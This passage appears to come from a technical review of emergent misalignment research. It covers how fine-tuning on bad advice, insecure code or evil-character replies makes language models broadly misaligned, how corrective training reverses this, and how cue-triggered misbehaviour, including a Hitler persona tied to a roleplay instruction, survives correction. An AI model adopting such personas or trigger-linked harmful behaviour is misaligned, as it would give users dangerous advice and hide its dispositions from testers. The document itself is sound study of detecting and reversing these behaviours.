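For changed weights, the corresponding experiment brings two copies of a model to the same final training conditions by different routes. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Pollanen treats a higher value of DPO's β setting as stronger training pressure. This interpretation is open to dispute because DPO derives from the reweighting formula given earlier, in which a higher β keeps the ideal result closer to the original model. But the comparison of routes doesn't depend on how β is interpreted.

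Pollanen trained one copy of Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 steps at β = 0.01. Each route was run with five seeds, and each model's score was the log-probability it assigned to the correct answer minus the log-probability it assigned to a wrong one.

| Test | Number of items | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
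| Logic | 3 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | 4 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | 2 | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen reads this as hysteresis and compares it to metal that stays hardened after working. However, the second route had twice as many training steps. Pollanen presents the extra steps as making the worse result more striking, but they could equally have caused it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, some models became misaligned just from further training on the same data after they had learned the task.

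Training a third copy for 400 steps at β = 0.01 throughout would settle this. If it also lost its ability in logic, the length of training would explain the result. If it stayed near +0.29, the earlier period at 0.02 would be responsible. If the second route restarted the learning rate or the optimizer at step 200, the control would have to do the same. Extending the final phase to 400 or 800 steps would show whether the two routes eventually reach the same result, in which case the difference was only a delay.

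The statistical evidence is also weak. A second test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625 for logic. This is the lowest value the test can produce with five pairs, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values of 0.032 and 0.021 would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. Results also varied widely between runs. In Pollanen's main series, a single run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 for resisting false claims, while the five runs in the table averaged −0.75, a gap about twice as large as the difference between the routes.

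Most of these items measure capabilities. Only resistance to false claims is close to a disposition, and the difference on that item was not significant. Even a firm result would therefore show that training history can have a lasting effect on a model, but not that it had created or unmasked a set of values.

A version of the test better suited to dispositions would start with two identical models and expose only one to bad data. Both would then get the same ordinary training while the experimenter tracked the gap in their behaviour. The ordinary data should not be chosen to oppose the bad behaviour, because that would be corrective training rather than withdrawal. Rao and colleagues could move models back and forth between misalignment and alignment with corrective training. If the gap closed, that would mean ordinary training works against the behaviour. If it stayed open, the exposure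 may have built something durable, or the ordinary data may have had no bearing on the behaviour. For example, a malicious persona tied to a trigger word might survive because ordinary data would hardly ever contain the word.

The size of the gap also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models for one round, then trained them in the opposite direction until their behaviour scored the same as at the start, which left no hysteresis gap in behaviour. But the models still gave the data from the first round a higher probability than the original model did, and the excess generally grew with the length of that round. The speed with which they later relearned also depended on their training history.

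## How much corrective training reverses the change

After the exposure stops, only further training can change a fine-tuned model's weights, so the amount of corrective training needed to restore the old behaviour looks like a more direct test. Usually, though with exceptions in both cases, a selected persona takes little training to reverse because the Assistant is still in the model's repertoire, while a disposition that training built piece by piece takes roughly as much training to undo as it took to build.

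### Comparing the two doses

The experimenter trains a model on bad data, measures the behaviour at each dose, and finds the dose D_on at which it reaches half its final rate. The next step is to train the finished model on good data in increasing amounts and find the dose D_off at which half of the rise has gone. The reversal ratio is

r = D_off / D_on.

A ratio far below 1 means that the change took much less training to undo than to produce. Comparing total doses instead can exaggerate the difference. OpenAI used 120 corrective examples and 6,000 bad ones, which gives a total-dose ratio of 0.02. But if GPT-4o was already halfway to its final rate after 1,000 bad examples, the ratio could be as high as 0.12.

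Percentages can also make a partial reversal look complete. Suppose the belief formula also holds for fine-tuning, and 6,000 bad examples raise a persona's log-odds from −9 to −1.4. The rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.01% to 20%. Lowering the log-odds by only 3.2 then brings the rate down to 1%, which is hard to tell from zero with a few hundred answers. With α = 0.5 and good examples as strong as the bad ones, this takes about 1,060 good examples, less than a fifth of the original dose, but more than half of the shift in log-odds remains. The reversal would look this easy whether or not the persona was latent. Plotting log-odds, or a continuous measure such as M, makes the remaining shift visible.

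### What the comparison has to hold constant

The good and bad examples should differ only in being good or bad. Their length matters because the model learns from every token of a reply. A hundred replies of 50 tokens contain 5,000 tokens, while a hundred replies of 200 tokens contain 20,000, so equal numbers of examples can hide a fourfold difference in dose. The examples should also share a format. If an experimenter corrects a model trained on insecure code by training it on good health advice, the replies change from bad to good but also from code to prose, and either change could explain the improvement.

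The corrective run should match the bad training in number of updates, batch size and learning rate. A restart can easily break the match in learning rate, because the bad training usually ends with a rate near zero and the corrective run starts again near the full rate. The first few dozen corrective steps can then move the weights much further than the last few dozen steps of the bad training did.

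The experiment also needs a branch that receives only neutral training, such as ordinary chat, for the same number of steps. If E is the rate of misaligned answers, the share of the change that good content reverses beyond what neutral training does is

(E_neutral − E_corrective) / (E_start − E_original),

where E_start is the rate before any correction and E_original is the rate in the model before exposure. Finally, an unexposed copy should receive the corrective data as well. If that copy starts refusing more questions, for example, the experimenter knows that the corrective data can reduce misaligned answers simply by making the model answer less often.

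### The re-alignment of GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* measured how much training it took both to cause misalignment and to reverse it. In mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for subtly wrong health advice but only at 75% for insecure code. The "toxic persona" feature became more active at 5% bad data, or 300 examples, when the model's answers still scored zero for misalignment.

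The researchers took the model trained entirely on insecure code and trained it further in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when the new training used secure code (a single ambiguous case), and 0.5% when it used correct health advice. The 120 examples in OpenAI's summary correspond to 30 steps, though the paper also gives a figure of 200. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 120 good examples would have lowered a rate of 20% only to about 8%, so the recovery was faster than the percentage scale alone would explain.

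Secure code has the same format as insecure code, so a switch from code to prose cannot explain the recovery. But both branches used correct answers. Without a neutral branch, the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery any further training would have produced.

On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The experimenters suggest that good data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while good data from the same domain undoes more of the original training. The narrow habit of writing insecure code and the broad disposition therefore need separate estimates of how much corrective training reverses them.

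### Why OpenAI infers a persona

Quick recovery is a small part of OpenAI's case for a latent persona. A larger part is the toxic persona feature, which activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a transgressive character. The feature's peak activity separated these role-play prompts from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

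*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also suggests why training would make this persona feature more active. When the experimenters added the feature to the original GPT-4o without changing any weights, the model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the feature helped the model predict bad answers even before training, so training on those answers could reduce the loss by strengthening the feature.

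Another argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each one. A score conveys far less information than a finished answer to imitate, yet OpenAI's o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. The experimenters conclude that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Excess description length makes this reasoning precise, although the experimenters did not measure the information in bits.

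These results are better evidence for a persona than the speed of recovery is, because they concern what was in the model before or during the exposure. The experimenters warn that their quick re-alignment applies to this type of misalignment and does not imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind.

### Repeated cycles and the length of answers

If misalignment is a persona that training can switch on and off, training should be able to do this repeatedly. Rao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model in three consecutive phases, using either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe ones. They tested both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter, and measured misalignment by asking eight everyday questions 50 times each.

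In the bad-good-bad cycle, misaligned answers rose sharply when the risky phase began. The model recovered within the first 40 examples of the safe phase and stayed aligned through the second risky phase. In the good-bad-good cycle, the rate of misaligned answers fluctuated more, but misalignment still appeared in the risky phase. Comparing 40 examples with 6,000 makes the speed of the recovery seem more striking than it is, since the misalignment had also appeared soon after the risky training began.

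The corrected model's resistance to a second corruption was more surprising. The same risky data strongly affected a fresh model but had almost no effect on one that had already been corrupted and corrected, which looked like hysteresis. If this result had held up, it would have suggested that correction added some lasting protection rather than just selecting the Assistant again.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the answers similar in length, they could misalign a corrected model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They did not isolate why length mattered. Longer answers may have given the model more training per example, which would make the safe phase a larger dose than the risky phase that followed.

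When answer length is controlled for, the evidence no longer shows that a corrected model resists a second corruption, but bad advice still misaligns the model and good advice still realigns it. The effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. Rao and colleagues write that the rapid recovery largely disappeared with this control, but their results with matched answers still show re-alignment soon after the safe phase begins. The original figure of 40 examples is therefore unreliable, but they give no new count to replace it. OpenAI's result comes from a different model and different data, so it needs its own length control.

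The repeated cycles also let Rao and colleagues look several times for the phase transition that Turner and colleagues had reported in the weights. They saw an isolated spike in the first risky phase, but it did not recur in later phases. The direction of the adapter's movement oscillated throughout, with larger swings in the later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. If each phase flipped the same internal switch, each should have shown a similar spike. This result weakens the case for a sharp switch, but it doesn't rule out a persona, which could gain and lose influence gradually.

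### Correction compared with neutral training

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of corrective and neutral training. Epifano also used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training a rank-1 adapter in one layer on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Across three training seeds, the misalignment rate averaged 28.5%, based on 1,120 answers per model. Epifano then trained each model for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples.

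| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Correct answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Model before any exposure | 0.6% | 86 |

Training on ordinary chat reduced misalignment by 13.6 points, and training on corrective answers reduced it by 26.1. More than half of the apparent effect of the corrective answers therefore also occurred with ordinary chat. By the formula for good content, the remaining 12.5 points are 45% of the change that the exposure produced. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.8 to 19.2, but well above zero.

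The three sets had the same number of examples and steps, and the chat answers matched the corrected answers to the original questions in length. Each set had between 113,000 and 130,000 reply tokens. The chat prompts were much longer, but training did not score the model on them.

The two kinds of training still differed in how much the model had to learn. Its loss on chat fell only from 0.63 to 0.57, because it already predicted such replies well, while its loss on the corrected medical answers fell from 1.49 to 1.18. Epifano suggests that the repair comes from examples the model gets wrong. If so, the doses were probably unequal even though the number of steps was the same, and some of the 12.5 points may reflect how much the model learned rather than how good the material was. Training on neutral examples that the model initially predicts as badly as the medical answers would test this.

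Correct answers to other medical questions reversed the change as well as corrected answers to the original questions did. This fits a more general disposition better than thousands of separately learned bad answers that each needed correcting, but the disposition could have existed before the exposure or been created by it.

After further training, the models gave few misaligned answers but still differed from the original model. Their medical quality was more than 10 points lower, and they refused at different rates. The original model gave 124 answers that looked like refusals, compared with 71 to 80 per model after correction on the original questions and 139 to 151 after ordinary chat, in samples of the same size. Epifano used only one amount of further training, so the experiment provides one point on the reversal curve but not D_off. It also did not test whether the repair would last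 or whether cues could still trigger misalignment.

In the other main experiment, Epifano edited the bad data before any training. With the number of training steps held constant, deleting half of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. Most of the reduction from replacement therefore came from adding good examples, so removing bad data and adding good data need separate dose-response curves.

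### Corrections that do not match the cause

An even broader range of data can restore alignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 training sets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They misaligned a model with bad answers from one set at a time, then retrained it on good answers from each of the 12.

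Most corrective sets brought the misalignment rate close to zero whichever task had caused the problem, even though the misalignment itself depended strongly on the task. A model trained on bad tutoring, for instance, misbehaved more when tutoring than a model trained on bad critiques did. If the bad training had built a separate disposition for each task, training on good summaries should have done little to correct bad tutoring. A shared persona would explain the result, but so would a strong default character that almost any good data can restore. Training on accurate summaries of sports articles is also close to neutral training, so the experiment may not separate the two kinds of correction.

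Neutral data do not always work. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes until its average score on four tests of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49 out of 1. They then tried four kinds of corrective training, each with 2,000 examples: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, and a task in which the model had to recognize its own summaries. All four lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08.

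Tagade and colleagues also tested a fifth kind of corrective data on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in which the task was to count the words in a passage. Counting reduced the misalignment that followed training on unpopular tastes or risky financial advice, but not the misalignment from bad medical advice. They attribute the difference to how each exposure had affected the model's ability to count. Training on unpopular tastes had damaged this ability considerably and financial advice slightly, while medical advice had improved it. They propose that corrective training works only by restoring abilities that the exposure damaged.

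Three kinds of bad data are too few to establish this rule, and the financial advice result fits it poorly because the recovery was large even though the damage was slight. Still, an experimenter who used only word counting as corrective data would have concluded that the medical misalignment could not be reversed, although correct advice brought it close to its original level. A failure to reverse misalignment can therefore count as evidence of a deep disposition only after at least one other kind of corrective data has also failed.

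### The claim that character training lasts longer

All of these experiments trained the model on wrong advice, bad code or odd tastes and left it to generalize. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* trained the character directly. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies to ordinary questions that GPT-5 wrote while playing an evil assistant, with 6,000 replies in each of three domains. In one health reply, the assistant takes pleasure in the user's ankle pain and recommends letting it get worse. The resulting models showed far more misalignment than models trained on incorrect advice, and the character carried over to other domains. Their general knowledge hardly changed, while the models trained on incorrect advice lost some of theirs.

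The paper calls the behavioural changes produced by training a character "substantially more durable" than those produced by training on incorrect advice. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments measured the changes' strength and transfer across domains but never applied corrective training. If a reversal test confirmed it, that would suggest that training a character has a deeper effect than training bad answers.

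Testing it would require models that start at the same rate of misalignment. On the log-odds scale, a model that misbehaves 90% of the time is 3.6 units above one that misbehaves 20% of the time, so it would need more correction even if both dispositions had the same origin. In this study, the models trained on incorrect advice had almost no misalignment to reverse. The experimenter could stop the character training early, once the model reaches a misalignment rate that training on incorrect advice can also produce, and then give both models the same corrective doses.

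Such a test would also check the explanation Tagade and colleagues propose. If corrective training works by repairing damaged abilities, it should have little effect on a model trained to be evil, whose abilities are mostly intact. If it works by making the Assistant more probable, it should still succeed.

### Why a new disposition may reverse easily

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt the reversal test's assumption that whatever training builds is hard to remove. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's post-training because what the model learned from the largest body of data is hardest to change. They call the tendency to return to it elasticity.

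Their theory, like excess description length, treats prediction as compression. A model has to divide its limited capacity among all its training data. A large dataset makes up more of the total encoded length, so fitting it well saves more bits. When new data change how the capacity is divided, the model loses much more of its fit to a small dataset than to a large one.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. Pulling on the chain applies the same force F to every spring, and the weakest stretches furthest. In the model, the relation is

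F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL,

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and ΔD_KL is the change in the statistical distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. Because the product is the same for every dataset, one that is 100 times smaller moves 100 times further from the model's predictions. In their experiments, a model's performance on what it had learned in alignment training fell quickly under further fine-tuning, then much more slowly once its behaviour was close to that of the pretrained model. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

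The same argument applies to a disposition taught with 6,000 examples. If post-training used 600,000 examples, the new disposition would be a spring 100 times weaker than the Assistant, and a little further training would disturb it long before it disturbed the Assistant. For example, the model knew nothing about the invented assistant Pangolin before fine-tuning, and a few examples of Pangolin answering in English would probably end its habit of answering in German. Such a quick reversal would show that the habit was shallow, but not that it dated from pretraining.

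This argument is uncertain for two reasons. First, the theory ignores the order in which the model saw the data, but in real training the most recent data can have a large influence. Second, elasticity pulls the model towards pretraining, and the pretrained model is not the Assistant. Ji and colleagues' main result concerns an aligned model losing its alignment, while recovery from emergent misalignment goes in the opposite direction. The argument therefore also assumes that post-training, as the larger and earlier dataset, pulls the model in the same way.

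Some indirect evidence supports that assumption. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another result from Ji and colleagues, who found that training a model away from alignment gave a lower loss than training it towards alignment. In the cycles of Rao and colleagues, by contrast, safe answers required smaller updates than risky ones. In both cases, the easier direction led back to what earlier training had established. The evidence from the cycles is weaker because the safe answers were initially longer, and averaging over longer answers can also make updates smaller.

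### Why an unmasked persona may persist

The opposite assumption, that an unmasked persona is easy to suppress again, depends on what the exposure did to the restraint on it. In the earlier example, post-training lowered a persona's log-odds from −2 to −6. If the exposure erased that effect, the rate of misaligned answers would rise from 0.2% to 12%, and correction would have to repeat training that may originally have taken hundreds of thousands of examples. The amount of corrective training needed would then suggest a new and deeply learned disposition, even though the persona was old. If the exposure only made the restraint less active, a few suitable examples might restore it.

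OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reported signs of a weakened restraint in features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many of these features relate to answering questions and giving advice. The one that declined most is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and in web text it responds to clear, practical explanations. Adding this feature back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and made no more than 1% of the answers incoherent.

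Removing these features from the original GPT-4o had a much weaker effect. Many of the features that best restored alignment produced little misalignment when suppressed. By contrast, the toxic persona feature produced misalignment when strengthened and restored alignment when suppressed. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. A damaged restraint may therefore contribute to misalignment, but it doesn't seem sufficient to cause it. The restraint also isn't simply refusal training, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on bad advice had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse.

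The protective effect also appears in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), restoring a single suppressed feature lowered the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model, from 20.7% to 2.5% in a Qwen model, and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Google's Gemma 2. The models' incoherence did not fall, so the restored feature acted on the misalignment rather than on the general quality of the answers.

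The self-recognition experiments are further evidence that a weakened Assistant contributes to misalignment. Tagade and colleagues asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each, and most gave many different and often false answers. They also trained models to identify their own summaries using random labels. This training contained no harmful advice, but it worsened the misalignment from bad data whether it came before or after that data. They conclude that emergent misalignment destabilizes the aligned character rather than installing a coherent bad one. GPT-4.1 was an exception after training on insecure code, since it still identified itself correctly unless the prompt asked for an answer as Python code.

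If the Assistant's features were suppressed but intact, that would explain the quick recoveries, because good examples would only need to reactivate them. But adding a feature at a strength the experimenter chooses could also overpower a persona without repairing anything. To tell which happened, an experimenter can measure the Assistant's features and the persona's at each corrective dose, without adding or removing either. In GPT-4o, the 35 steps of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. By the end of the corrective training, the toxic persona feature was less active but had not returned to its original level.

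## Testing what remains after apparent recovery

A corrected model that answers the usual test questions normally may not have fully recovered. The disposition may survive in situations the questions don't cover, or it may have become too rare for the test to detect. The model may also have kept much of what it learned from the exposure, so that a little further training would bring the behaviour back.

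Tests can miss even a strong tendency if the cue that triggers it is rare. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 25% of prompts that contain a certain cue, and one prompt in 500 contains it. A random sample of 1,000 prompts then has a 61% chance of producing no misaligned answers. Putting likely cues into the prompts, measuring how fast the behaviour returns under renewed exposure, and examining the model's internal activity are more efficient ways to find such a tendency than asking more questions of the same sort.

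### Prompts that resemble the training data

*Conditional misalignment* tested whether harmless data remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. For one experiment, the researchers generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. The recipe for baked cod, for instance, called for crushed oleander leaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

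They then asked each model the eight questions often used to test for emergent misalignment, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. These are three of the results for GPT-4o after training on 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Ordinary version | Version about fish or the sea |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
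| What to do about boredom | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates are low, and with 100 answers sampled per question, 1.4% is little more than one answer. But an investigator who asked only the ordinary versions would have found nothing wrong. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text gives a rate of zero for ordinary questions at every mixture, but its detailed results show some misaligned answers to them, mostly from GPT-4.1, even when poisonous recipes made up only 10% of the mixture.

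A second experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Ordinary prompts | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

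The same GPT-4o models could yield very different dose-response curves depending on the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the threshold would appear to be above 90% insecure code, since Betley and colleagues found a 20% rate of misaligned answers when all the training examples were insecure. With the coding prompt, most of the rise has already happened by the time 20% of the examples are insecure.

This is probably because the mixture makes the cue useful. Requests for code always come with bad replies and conversations with good ones, so a model that learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart can predict both kinds of reply. When every example is insecure code, training doesn't penalize the model for behaving badly everywhere.

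In the dose-response experiments, the rate under the coding prompt fell on some individual questions as the share of insecure code rose, including one that offers the model a wish. To check this, the experimenters trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. The confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A cue test needs several questions, because an investigator who used only the wish question might conclude that a larger exposure had done less harm.

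Other coding cues worked too, including a template for a web program and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

### What survived 10,000 corrective examples

The experimenters also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then corrected it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. The largest dose was more than 80 times the 120 examples that had seemed sufficient in OpenAI's experiment. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. The original GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was 0%.

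The absolute numbers are small. Three seeds, eight questions and 100 answers per question make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one under ordinary prompts. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, and if all ten came from those two, the rate there was about 1.6%. But the pattern recurred with a different set of harmless conversations and in GPT-4.1, and some misalignment remained in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 corrective examples.

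Log-odds show more clearly what the correction did. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4o's rates before correction were 20% under ordinary prompts and 65% under prompts that evoke coding.

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that evoke coding | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20% (−1.4) | 65% (+0.6) | 2.0 |
| After 10,000 conversations | about 0.04% (−7.8) | 0.41% (−5.5) | 2.3 |

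The corrective conversations lowered the log-odds of a misaligned answer by about six units in both settings and left the effect of the cue roughly unchanged. The comparison is approximate because the two rows may not use the same coding prompt and the last row is based on few answers. But it suggests that the correction made bad behaviour less likely everywhere without removing its link to code. The conversations contained no coding templates, so they provided little evidence about how the Assistant behaves when given one. Corrective data that include the cue, such as secure code, might weaken the link.

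The result is also a reason to re-examine the teaching control from the original insecure-code experiment, where models seemed well aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. When the experimenters placed the test questions inside a similar request for class materials, GPT-4.1 models with this training gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. The stated good purpose therefore prevented most of the harm in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it partly became a cue for misaligned answers.

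### A new cue for an old persona

The clearest case of a new cue attached to an old persona involves Adolf Hitler. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in a distinctive format. In an earlier study, models trained this way took on the Hitler persona when they saw the format, and when asked their name, they then gave it as Hitler 31% of the time.

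To prevent this, the experimenters added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to give the model an innocent explanation for the strange answers. It mostly worked when the instruction was absent during the test. When the instruction was present, the models identified as Hitler almost every time. The persona also appeared at substantial rates under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. Under the instruction to be funny, some models never named Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

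Fine-tuning unmasked an existing persona and created its link to a cue, as with the trigger words that Betley and colleagues used. GPT-4.1 had already learned about Hitler in pretraining, but nothing there would have linked him to an instruction about roleplaying.

The same description probably fits the insecure-code models, although the evidence is less direct. Their misbehaviour under the coding prompt extends far beyond programming, which suggests an older persona. The original GPT-4o misbehaved 0% of the time under the same prompt, so the link to coding is new. To check whether the coding prompt brings out the persona, an experimenter could measure OpenAI's toxic persona feature in the same model with and without the prompt.

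Cue tests are much better at finding a hidden disposition than at ruling one out. An investigator who knows the training data can copy its topics and formats, but someone who has only the finished model must guess them. The prompt that told models to avoid unexpected characters shows how hard it can be to guess the right cue. A broader range of tests helps. *Conditional misalignment* describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

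### How fast the behaviour returns

Relearning speed can reveal what a correction has left behind without requiring anyone to guess a cue. If T₁ is the amount of training that first produced the behaviour, and T₂ is the amount needed to bring it back after correction, then

savings = 1 − T₂/T₁.

If the behaviour first took 100 steps to reach a rate of 10%, and only 20 steps to reach it again, savings are 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. Savings are zero if the second time took as long as the first, and negative if it took longer. The measure comes from nineteenth-century research on human memory, in which Hermann Ebbinghaus used it to detect memories that people could no longer recall.

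*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a theory of why a model might relearn quickly. It describes each training step as the result of two forces. The driving force depends on whether the training data look more like the model's own good replies or its bad ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current predictions and works against whichever kind of reply is dominant.

In the simplest case, each reply is a single token and training on one reply has no direct effect on the scores of others. Let S be the share of the model's replies that are good. Among its good replies, gᵢ is the share of reply i, and among its bad replies, bᵢ is the share of reply i. The share of reply i in the training data is pᵢ, and η is the learning rate. One step then changes S by approximately

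ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [Σ pᵢ(gᵢ − bᵢ) − S·Σ gᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σ bᵢ²].

The first sum is the driving force, and the other two terms make up the rebound force. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are good and 10% are bad, with each group spread evenly over ten possible replies. The rebound force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Training on the ten good replies adds a driving force of +0.1, for a total of +0.02. Training on the ten bad replies instead adds −0.1, for a total of −0.18. The bad data therefore move the model nine times as fast as more good data would.

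When 90% of a model's replies are bad, the numbers reverse and good data have the ninefold advantage. The formula has no term for which state came first, so we should expect a quick reversal whether the behaviour was old or new.

The rebound also depends on how varied the good replies are. If the model had only one good reply, such as a fixed refusal, the sum of squares for good replies would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the rebound force would grow from −0.08 to −0.89. In experiments with safety training, models that had learned a single refusal sentence did lose their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when both started from the same safety score. This happened with both harmful data and ordinary instructions. An investigator comparing how easily two dispositions reverse should therefore check that their training examples were equally varied.

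### Faster return after longer exposure

A correction can restore S without restoring the mix of replies within each group. Suppose that before exposure a model's bad replies were spread evenly over 100 kinds, and that the exposure concentrated them in ten. Correction then makes bad replies as rare as before, but the remaining ones still belong to those ten kinds. If the model is exposed to the same bad data again, the overlap between the data and its bad replies is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so this part of the driving force is ten times stronger. The paper calls the resulting faster return of bad replies the rehearsal priming effect.

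To test it, the experimenters used base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that had received only light instruction training. They trained each model on bad advice, corrected it with good advice, and then trained it on the bad advice again. The length of the first stage varied. The third stage began from the corrected checkpoint whose misalignment rate was closest to the original rate, so that the models would start it with similar rates.

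Correction was fast regardless of how long the first stage had lasted, but in the third stage the models with longer first exposures became misaligned again more quickly. The same happened when the experimenters trained models to give safe replies or to write positive or negative film reviews. The paper presents the speeds as curves without step counts, so savings can't be calculated from them.

The models were also less evenly matched at the start than their scores suggest. The misalignment test had only 44 prompts, and the experimenters accepted a difference of up to three percentage points from the original rate. Models at 1% and 3% could both count as recovered, but they differ by 1.1 units of log-odds, which could give one of them a head start.

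In the misalignment experiments, the first stage left a noisy trace in the models' predictions. In one Gemma run, the average log-probability per token of the bad advice rose from −2.32 in the original model to between −1.93 and −2.13 in the corrected models, but the rise was smallest after the longest first stage. Part of the rise may reflect familiarity with the subjects and format of the advice, which the corrective examples could also have taught. Testing a model trained only on the corrective examples would show how large that part is.

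### What savings say about the origin

High savings show that the corrected model contains a trace of the behaviour now. They don't show that the trace was there before the exposure, because the exposure itself may have left it. T₁ is the more informative number for that question, provided that the investigator measures it in a copy of the model that has never had the exposure. These invented examples show how the two numbers work together:

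| T₁ in the untouched model | T₂ after correction | Savings | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9 steps | 0.1 | The behaviour was close to the surface all along |
| 10 steps | 2 steps | 0.8 | It was close to the surface, and the exposure brought it closer |
| 500 steps | 20 steps | 0.96 | The exposure wrote something that the correction left in place |
| 500 steps | 480 steps | 0.04 | The correction removed nearly all of what the exposure had written |

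The first and third rows have similar values of T₂ but opposite histories, and the first and last rows have similar savings, so neither number is enough on its own.

A short T₁ suggests that the disposition was latent but doesn't prove it, since a model can also learn a new disposition quickly if it already has most of the parts. T₁ should be judged short or long against a baseline, such as the time the same model takes to learn other behaviours of similar difficulty at the same learning rate.

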